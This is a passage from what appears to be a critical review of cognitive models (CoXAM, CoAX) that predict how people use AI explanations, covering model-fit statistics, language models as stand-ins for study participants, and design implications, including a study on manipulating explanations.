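Every BIC the paper reports for CoXAM in this comparison is exactly twice the NLL, so it includes no penalty for the number of parameters. The next table adds that penalty, using 40 trials. The SHAP column is also twice the NLL, which corrects an apparent misprint (the paper gives 106.4 for the Hybrid group on wine, but twice 54.7 is 109.4).

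| Group | SHAP baseline | CoXAM as printed | CoXAM, two parameters | CoXAM, three parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine, Rules | 84.2 | 71.2 | 78.6 | 82.3 |
| Wine, Weights | 112.6 | 103.6 | 111.0 | 114.7 |
| Wine, Hybrid | 109.4 | 90.0 | 97.4 | 101.1 |
| Mushrooms, Rules | 100.4 | 91.6 | 99.0 | 102.7 |
| Mushrooms, Weights | 110.2 | 101.2 | 108.6 | 112.3 |
| Mushrooms, Hybrid | 102.0 | 93.2 | 100.6 | 104.3 |

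If all three of its parameters count, CoXAM falls behind the SHAP baseline in four of the six groups. But one of them, the margin, mainly affects how far people move the slider and may not affect which attribute they choose. If only the other two, κ and γ, count, CoXAM leads in all six groups, though by less than two points in four of them.

Neither version is quite fair to CoXAM, because BIC assumes that the parameters give the lowest possible NLL, whereas Bin Rawshan and colleagues minimised the sum of the NLL and the error in the size of the change. Fitting CoXAM to the choice of attribute alone might have given it a better score. CoXAM has a clear lead for the Hybrid group on wine, and both models are far better than random choice, which scores 143.3.

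A more informative baseline would assume that people repeat the previous attribute with a fixed probability. CoXAM attributes about 43% of the Rules group's trials to repeating an earlier change, so this baseline could show how much of the fit comes from habit alone.

### CoAX and the small neural network

Bin Rawshan and colleagues fitted each CoAX strategy to 18 answers at a time and kept the strategy with the lowest BIC. For comparison, they trained a decision tree, a nearest-neighbours model and a small neural network on the AI's outputs for the ten training cases, then tuned them to each person's answers. The table gives average BICs; predicting 18 answers by coin toss would give a BIC of 25.0.

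| Scores people trained with | CoAX | Decision tree | Nearest neighbours | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0 | 27.7 | 26.7 | 27.7 |
| Importance | 25.8 | 27.4 | 27.0 | 27.4 |
| Attribution | 25.7 | 26.7 | 22.3 | 21.3 |

The paper marks CoAX as the best model in all three rows, but for attribution the neural network and nearest neighbours have lower BICs. The coin toss also has a lower BIC than CoAX in every row.

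These figures can't be right if the researchers used the procedure they describe. CoAX's strategies included random guessing, which has no parameters. Since the researchers kept whichever strategy had the lowest BIC, no session should score above 25.0, so the average shouldn't either.

The error may well be in BIC's penalty for the number of parameters. CoAX has the best NLL in every row, and for attribution it averages 0.31 per trial, against 0.43 for the neural network. Its BIC of 25.7 implies about five parameters, but the paper lists only three for the strategy that all these participants used when the scores were visible. With three parameters, its BIC would be about 19.8, which would beat the neural network. CoAX's advantage with attribution scores therefore depends on its number of parameters, which the paper leaves unclear.

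The paper reports a correlation of .988 between CoAX's and people's average accuracy across types of explanation. The correlation calculated from the averages in its appendix is lower but still high, at about .96 for adult income and .95 for all three data sets together. But a correlation is unaffected if a model's accuracy is consistently too low. On adult income, CoAX was less accurate than people in all five conditions, by 2.7 to 7.9 percentage points. A designer could ignore this gap when choosing the best display, but not when predicting whether people will reach 80% accuracy.

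Bin Rawshan and colleagues also report a correlation of .952 between people and simulated users when they group the results by strategy. This comparison is partly circular because they sorted people by the strategy that best reproduced their answers, then checked that simulations of each strategy resembled the people assigned to it. They also left out the people whose answers looked most like guessing.

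### What would identify the mechanism

A good fit would not show that κ measures memory or that γ measures how much weight people give to time. One difficulty is that there is little data per person. The threshold κ mainly affects how much accuracy drops when the explanation is hidden. If a person did 20 trials with the explanation shown and 20 with it hidden, the standard error of their drop would be about 14 percentage points. That is about as large as the average drop in the Rules group, which was 11 points on wine and 15 on mushrooms, so any estimate of an individual's κ must be very uncertain.

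Researchers can check this with a parameter recovery test, in which they simulate users with known values of κ, γ and ν, fit the model to the simulated answers and compare the fitted values with the known ones. The same method would show how often the fitting procedure identifies the wrong strategy. Neither paper reports such a test, though it needs no new participants.

Response times would provide evidence about the inferred strategies that the answers alone cannot. By CoXAM's assumed times, tracing the visible wine tree should be about 2.5 seconds faster than going by impressions. If the inferred strategies are right, Hybrid-group participants the model labels as tree users should generally answer faster than those it labels as going by impressions. If their times are the same, either the labels or the assumed times are wrong.

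Eye tracking could test the labels more directly. Someone who crosses a threshold in the tree has to look at the node and at the wine's value for that node's attribute, whereas someone who repeats an earlier change doesn't have to look at either. Eye tracking would also show how many attributes a person reads, which both models currently estimate from answers.

Charging people for each second of thinking would test the fitted parameters as well as people's choice of strategy. The charge should raise γ without changing κ. If all the parameters changed together, they would not be measuring separate things.

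The selection of participants also limits the conclusions. The comprehension tests probably removed the people most likely to misread an explanation in ways that neither list of strategies includes. Both studies also tested lay people on small tables. A doctor reading thirty measurements may group them into syndromes or look only for abnormal values, and the models represent neither strategy.

No independent team seems to have replicated either model yet. The agreement between the two models is weak support for them, because the same three researchers built both, used similar screens and included wine in both studies.

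### Simulated users without human limits

*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* replaced people with a machine-learning agent in the forward task. It also compared agents with people on two other tasks. In one, both the agents and the people judged whether the AI's output would increase if a particular attribute increased. In the other, they judged whether the AI's training data had a fault, with an average age replacing some people's real ages.

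| Help given | Output change: agent | Output change: people | Data fault: agent | Data fault: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 94.5% | 69.4% | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| SHAP | 52.5% | 41.4% | 100% | 67.4% |
| GAM | 53.5% | 45.7% | 100% | 64.4% |
| No explanation | 55.6% | 48.6% | 67.3% | 40.7% |

(GAM is a model that adds up a separate curve for each attribute. The agents had 16 training examples in the output task and saw 1,000 cases at a time in the fault task, where the last row includes the AI's predictions.)

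The agents correctly identified which explanations would help people in each task. They were also far more accurate than people, and the researchers warn against using an agent's accuracy to predict people's. An agent measures how much useful information an explanation contains. Because it remembers and calculates without difficulty, the 25-point gap for LIME in the output task roughly shows how much of that information people fail to extract, and a cognitive model is needed to explain why.

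Some cognitive models of explanation do not make predictions that precise. *Development of a computational model of explanation to support Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Mueller, 2020) proposes a model in which people learn about an AI at two levels. They adjust their understanding intuitively through feedback, and they also build and test hypotheses. The conference abstract reports no comparison with people's answers.

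In *See What I Mean?*, Labarta, Hoang and colleagues (2025) propose a model called CUE, in which a person perceives an explanation, then comprehends it, then interprets it. They asked 455 people to judge from heatmaps whether an AI had classified images correctly, and varied the heatmaps' colours. People were right 51.4% of the time, and their accuracy was close to chance with all the colours. People with visual impairments reported more effort and less confidence than those without. The two groups also differed in how efficient they found the task, and this difference was larger with some colours than with others.

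Labarta and colleagues regard these results as support for CUE. But CUE does not specify how much accuracy should fall when perception is harder, so a drop in accuracy and no change would be equally consistent with it. CUE does cover perception, whereas CoXAM and CoAX assume that people perceive the screen correctly.

### Language models as participants

A language model can read the same instructions as a participant and answer the same questions, without needing a list of strategies. In an early test, Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs*, had seven language models repeat a study that compared counterfactual with causal explanations. The models reproduced most of the study's conclusions, but how closely they matched people depended on which model was used and on experimental settings such as the model's memory.

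Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, extended this to 14 models and five studies. They ask only whether a language model ranks explanations in the same order as people, and give a condition under which it will. Suppose people score higher with explanation A than with explanation B. A language model that mispredicts both scores will still preserve the order if its two errors differ by less than the gap between the human scores. For example, a model that overestimates everyone's score by 20 points can still rank the two explanations correctly.

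The condition is hard to meet when people's accuracy differs only slightly between explanation types. In one of the five studies, people learned to predict blood alcohol levels and were right 63.6% of the time with counterfactual explanations, 61.4% with causal ones and 59.0% with neither. If the language model's errors were inconsistent by three points, the order of either neighbouring pair could reverse. The language models also did a different task from the people. They had probably seen the real blood alcohol formula in training, so Kenny and colleagues had to replace the data with invented data.

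In another of the studies, 70 healthcare professionals used one of three types of explanation to improve an AI's training data. Twelve of the 14 language models ranked the three types in an order that correlated positively with the human order, but only five of the correlations were clearly distinguishable from zero. With three items, a random order would correlate positively half the time. Kenny and colleagues recommend using language models to complement user studies, not replace them.

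A test of reliance gave worse results. In the original experiment, people saw the beginning of an AI's answer, worded with strong, moderate or weak certainty, and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up. *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (Wang and Hu, 2026) compared language models' reliance rates with the published human rates for five subjects at each level of certainty. Qwen 72B's rates had a rank correlation of .87 with the human rates but differed from them by an average of 30.9 percentage points.

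Even the high correlation meant little, because a model can score well just by relying more on confident wording. A rule that ignores the subject and uses the average human rate for each level of certainty has a rank correlation of .94. Qwen 72B's estimates of the differences between subjects were off by 19.6 points on average, while assuming no differences would have been off by only 4.6. Wang and Hu tested fairly old open models, so stronger ones may do better. But a stronger model is not necessarily more like a person, since it may remember a threshold that a person would forget.

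Training on human data may not solve this. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) slightly reworded questions in ways that greatly changed their meaning. Language models then gave notably different answers from people, even CENTAUR, a model trained on responses from psychology experiments. Schröder and colleagues recommend checking language models against people for every new use.

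The same advice applies to CoXAM and CoAX, which have been tested mainly on the people whose answers set their parameters. Researchers could fairly easily compare CoXAM with a language model by giving the language model each participant's instructions and earlier trials, asking for the probability of the person's next answer, and calculating its NLL over the 40 trials. The language model would fit better if its average NLL in the forward task were lower than CoXAM's averages, which are between 18.9 and 21.5, and it would not need parameters fitted to each person.

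## What the models imply for designing explanations

Designers decide how much people have to read, calculate and remember, and can encourage some strategies over others, though they can't improve people's memory or change how much they value their time. CoXAM and CoAX make predictions about each of these design choices. These predictions are ideas to test, because the models fit individual people only loosely. Other remedies, such as making the AI's errors easy to see, paying for right answers or forcing people to stop and think, mainly affect whether people check the AI at all.

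### Less to read and calculate

In CoXAM, an extra attribute in a Weights explanation is worth using only if it adds enough accuracy to make up for the time it takes. The model therefore implies that designers should leave out attributes that matter little. It predicts no benefit from rounder numbers, because it assigns the same time to every calculation. This is probably a gap in the model, since students in the think-aloud study rounded the numbers themselves.

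Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues (2020) measured the effort of reading an explanation instead of assuming it. In *COGAM*, they compared charts of models that predict house prices. The simplest chart has one bar per attribute, showing a single factor. A generalized additive model (GAM) is usually more accurate, but its chart has a curve for each attribute and takes longer to read. COGAM combines the two by keeping curves where they matter most, replacing other curves with bars and dropping the least useful attributes.

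The researchers had 305 people each study and memorise one of 27 charts to measure how much reading time each element adds. Each bar added about 5%, each straight-line graph about 7% and a typical curve about 15%. In the fitted formula, extra bends made a curve quicker to read, which is hard to believe. The number of bends per curve hardly varied between charts, so the study could not really separate the effect of the bends from that of the curve.

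In the main study, nearly 400 people saw only bars, only curves or the COGAM mixture. They read the mixture as quickly as the bars and remembered it as well, while the curves took longer to read and were harder to remember. But when people had the chart in front of them and had to say how much the price would change if an attribute went from one value to another, they were most accurate with the curves and least accurate with the bars.

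To use a curve, a person reads two heights and subtracts, whereas to use a bar they have to multiply the change by a factor. One participant complained of "doing a large portion of the math". The bar, though simpler, therefore replaced some of the reading with calculation. The participants were also unusually good at reading charts, since only about a fifth of the people who started the study passed its chart-reading test.

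*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) found that seeing a model's workings made people worse at spotting and correcting its large mistakes. The experiments compared models that made identical predictions but used few or many attributes, with their workings either visible or hidden. The 2018 version of the paper reports 3,800 participants across the experiments. People predicted the model's output best when it used few attributes and its workings were visible, but they did not follow its predictions more closely when doing so would have helped them.

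The researchers attribute the missed mistakes to information overload. People may have focused on the factors instead of asking whether the case was unusual. A designer who tested only forward simulation would have chosen the clear model, whose errors were harder to catch.

### Less to remember

Some people need to predict what an AI will do when they can't see its explanation. In *Incremental XAI*, Bo, Hao and Lim (2024) tried to make factors for house prices easier to remember. A single list of factors for all houses is short but inaccurate, because extra space adds more to the price of a large house than to that of a small one. Separate lists for houses above and below 2,500 square feet are more accurate, but people have twice as many numbers to learn.

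The incremental version has one base list plus adjustments for large houses. In one example, every thousand square feet adds $95,000 to the price, and a further $120,000 if the house is large. To keep the adjustments few, the training procedure minimises

sum of squared errors + λ × sum of the adjustments' sizes

A larger λ pushes more adjustments to zero and makes the explanation less accurate. On average, the single list differed from the AI's price by $68,400, the separate lists by $48,500, the incremental list by $53,800, and LIME, which produces a new list for every house, by $32,400.

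CoXAM's memory equation suggests that the base factors should be easier to recall than factors on the separate lists, because people use them more often. If half of the houses are large, people use each base factor in every trial but each factor on the separate lists in only half of the trials. Doubling the number of uses raises activation by about 0.7. With the memory noise from the earlier examples (s = 0.3), that would raise a 50% chance of recalling a factor to about 90%. For a large house, though, people would also have to recall the adjustments.

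Bo and colleagues tested the four versions on 160 people. For each of 30 houses, participants estimated the AI's price without the explanation, then with it, and then saw the answer. Without the explanation, people who had the incremental or single list took an average of 46.8 seconds, compared with 55.7 for the other two groups. Errors averaged about $270,000 with the single list and $173,000 across the other three groups.

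The improvement in memory was less clear, since recall of most factors did not differ significantly between the versions. People remembered the constant better with the incremental list than with the single list or LIME, but not significantly better than with the separate lists, so the incremental list's main advantage over separate lists was saving time. The study also showed houses of both sizes at random, so it tested the layout of the explanation and not whether people should learn the general case before its exceptions.

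Brian Lim co-authored COGAM, *Incremental XAI* and both cognitive models, so a replication by another group would add more than a further study by his own.

### Encouraging a better strategy

Bin Rawshan and colleagues propose tutorials that teach reliable strategies and warn people about common misreadings. According to CoXAM, the right strategy to teach depends on the data. People using weights should rely on impressions for the wine data and arithmetic for the mushroom data. A designer could run both strategies on a sample of cases before writing the tutorial.

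Teaching people the better strategy may help only a little, because CoXAM's simulated users mostly chose it without any teaching. In the CoAX study, treating importance scores as attribute values was a serious but rare mistake. A tutorial could probably do more for the larger group that seemed to ignore the scores. Bin Rawshan and colleagues also suggest prompting people to think about which attributes matter in each case, so they don't always look at the same few. Neither study compared different tutorials or prompts.

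Better evidence supports showing signed scores instead of unsigned ones. In the CoAX study, people who could see signed scores matched the AI's output more often than people who could see unsigned scores, by 6 to 33 percentage points depending on the data set. Signed scores had no consistent advantage once people could no longer see them. Bin Rawshan and colleagues suggest that image heatmaps may have a problem similar to that of unsigned scores if they leave out the evidence against an output.

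### Experiments on simulated people

Bin Rawshan and colleagues then used CoAX to explore designs that would be expensive to test on people. They created 100 simulated participants per condition, with the same mix of strategies and memory limits as the real participants, and had them predict an AI's output on the wine and forest data.

| What the researchers varied | No scores in view | Unsigned scores in view | Signed scores in view |
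|---|---|---|---|
| Training cases, from 1 to 13 | Accuracy rises, then levels off | More accurate than without scores | Most accurate, and level from the start |
| Attributes, from 1 to 9 | Accuracy falls | Adding attributes does less harm | Accuracy rises |
| Four methods of computing scores | Least accurate | More accurate than without scores | Most accurate with every method |

SHAP and LIME gave similar results, though LIME's signed scores helped less. A simpler method called input gradients did worst. Bin Rawshan and colleagues attribute this to its lack of desirable mathematical properties, including completeness, which means the scores add up to the change in the AI's output they are meant to explain.

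These results are hypotheses that have not yet been tested with people. The most interesting one, that extra attributes help when signed scores are shown and hurt when there are no scores, follows partly from how CoAX works. Its simulated users add up signed scores without errors and with no penalty for the time it takes, so nine scores are as easy to use as one. Real people with a high γ might look only at the longest bars, as some students did.

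Bin Rawshan and colleagues suggest that extra attributes hurt because of information overload. Extra attributes may also hurt because a simulated user without scores has to work out from a few examples which attributes separate the two types. The more attributes there are, the more likely a useless one is to look informative by chance.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' results seem to conflict with the hypothesis, since people predicted a clear model's output better when the model had few attributes. But their participants had to multiply factors, whereas CoAX's users only had to add scores. Researchers could test the hypothesis directly by giving different groups three, six or nine attributes, with or without signed scores.

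### Whether an explanation can help at all

In ordinary use, people can usually see the AI's output, unlike in the forward task, so adding up the signed scores only gives them an answer they already have. A design that raises accuracy in the forward task may therefore not improve real decisions.

In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) judge an explanation by how much it improves a decision. They start with an ideal decision-maker who can calculate without limit and knows how often each combination of attributes and AI outputs occurs with each true outcome. If this person already sees the attributes x and the AI's prediction f(x), an explanation does not improve their decision.

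The proof is short. A standard explanation z is itself calculated from the attributes and the prediction, so anyone who knows both could in principle work it out. Seeing z therefore leaves the probability of each true outcome s unchanged:

P(s | x, f(x), z) = P(s | x, f(x))

The best decision stays the same too. By the same argument, even the AI's prediction is useless to an ideal decision-maker who can see all of the AI's inputs.

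An explanation can therefore help real people only by making up for their limits. Some people work with degraded information, for example because they have forgotten or ignored part of it. Others have the right beliefs but choose inconsistently. These limits roughly match the memory and noise parameters in CoXAM. Unlike the ideal decision-maker, real people may also not know all the relevant statistics, so they can benefit from learning something about wine. But someone who knows nothing about wine or the AI can't judge the explanation, so it will help them only if it directly indicates the right answer.

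Before designing an explanation, a designer can calculate how much it could improve people's decisions. Suppose half of the wines in a shop are good, and a buyer making perfect use of the measurements would judge 85% of them correctly. Guessing would get 50% right, so the measurements can improve accuracy by at most 35 percentage points. If buyers already get 80% right with the AI's prediction, an explanation can add at most five points.

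Guo and colleagues applied this approach to two earlier experiments. In one, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews and were not very good at it. Highlighting the words that mattered to the AI raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points (95% interval 7 to 13), while highlighting random words raised it by 7 points (3 to 10). Most of the benefit may therefore not have depended on which words were highlighted. Perhaps any highlighting made people more willing to accept the AI's verdict, which would help if the AI was better at the task than they were.

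In the other experiment, people judged whether product reviews were positive or negative. Explanations changed their accuracy by between −2 and +1 points. Guo and colleagues found that most of the explanations added almost no useful information beyond what people's own decisions already reflected. They say their test would have predicted the disappointing result. They recommend first testing people without explanations, then choosing explanations that supply the information those people missed.

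The method requires cases with known outcomes. It is harder to apply to text and images because almost every case is unique, so an ideal decision-maker could match each one to its recorded outcome and look perfect. Guo and colleagues therefore group similar cases, and the estimated room for improvement depends on how they group them.

They also disagree with researchers who think an explanation must let people verify the AI's answer. An explanation that shows that the AI is unreliable on a certain kind of case could lead people to use their own knowledge instead, even if it doesn't reveal the right answer. This is compatible with the cost-benefit account of the maze experiments if people then expect less benefit from accepting the AI's answer.

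### Steering people and exploiting the model

A model that predicts how people respond to an explanation can also help someone manipulate them. Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, trained models on people's decisions and used them to alter the explanations people saw. Explanations altered to help people significantly improved their decisions in most tasks, while explanations altered to cause harm increased people's bias against a protected group and made their decisions significantly less fair. People generally did not notice anything wrong with the explanations.

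Li and Yin were able to steer people using a model that predicted behaviour without describing memory or effort. A cognitive model could make such steering more precise. For example, a company could identify customers who value their time highly and give them a short, persuasive explanation that they are unlikely to check.

An auditor could recalculate the explanation from the AI and compare it with the one users see. That would catch crude alterations, but one output often has several defensible explanations, and a company could choose the most persuasive without showing anything false. Testing people's decisions would be more informative, especially if the test included cases where the AI was wrong.

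Designers can go wrong by optimising an explanation for a simulated user. Bin Rawshan and colleagues suggest training explanation methods on a neural network that imitates CoAX, but they also warn of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being a good one when people optimise for it. They worry that improving forward simulation could undermine other goals, such as counterfactual understanding or appropriate trust.

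The optimiser could also exploit mistakes in the model. Suppose a tree has one threshold, at 11% alcohol, and a wine has 11.2%. Under Bin Rawshan and colleagues' printed formula for CoXAM, the evidence is 0.2, and a simulated user with a = ν = 1 follows the tree 60% of the time. If the screen shows alcohol in parts per thousand, the evidence becomes 2 and the user follows the tree 98% of the time, unless the model rescales the values first. An optimiser would learn to change the units, even though this wouldn't help a real reader.

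For Weights, CoXAM treats the evidence as perfectly clear when a user considers only one attribute, so an optimiser might hide any attribute that conflicted with the most important one. With CoAX, an optimiser might keep adding signed scores because the model assigns no cognitive cost to reading them. Designers can reduce this risk by using the simulation only to choose a few candidates, then testing those on new people. The test should include a measure the optimiser did not try to improve, such as how many of the AI's errors people catch.

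### Explanations written by language models

CoXAM and CoAX start with attributes and numbers that are already separate on the screen, but a person reading an explanation from a language model must first work out what it claims. For example, the sentence "The high alcohol suggests Type 2, although the vinegar taint counts slightly against it" makes one claim for Type 2 and one against it, and indicates their strength only vaguely. The reader has no numbers to multiply, so the closest strategy in CoXAM is going by impressions.

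Bin Rawshan and colleagues propose extending CoAX with a component that parses sentences, or with a language model that turns the text into attributes. The second option would be easier to build, but a language model might find claims a hurried person would miss, and the simulation would then overestimate what people understand. Abdul and colleagues suggest measuring the effort of reading text by dividing the text into chunks at sentence or idea boundaries. This would require a new calibration, because the time it takes to read a bar is a poor predictor of the time it takes to understand a sentence.

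In one experiment, Guo and colleagues tested written descriptions on a language model instead of people. They trained one small language model on toxic comments and another on non-toxic ones, then used a sparse autoencoder to find patterns in the models' internal activity. A larger language model, Qwen3-14B, described these patterns and used the descriptions to judge which kind of comments a small model had been trained on. Its accuracy did not improve with one or two descriptions but rose by 4 percentage points with five. By the researchers' calculation, three descriptions contained nearly all the useful information, so Qwen3-14B failed to extract much of it. It is unknown whether people would extract more or less.

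The proof that an explanation adds nothing for an ideal reader assumes that the explanation comes entirely from information the reader already has. This may not hold for a language model's explanation, which may contain new evidence if it cites, for example, a medical trial that a doctor has never seen. The doctor still has to find the relevant claim, open the source and compare the two, so a link next to each claim should make checking more worthwhile than a list of sources at the end.

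Memory limits and the value people put on their time should matter for text explanations as well as tables, but the strategies and evidence formulas in CoXAM and CoAX are specific to tables. To model how people use text, researchers would probably have to begin as Bin Rawshan and colleagues did, by asking people to think aloud. They could then see which claims people pick out, which they skip and when they stop reading.
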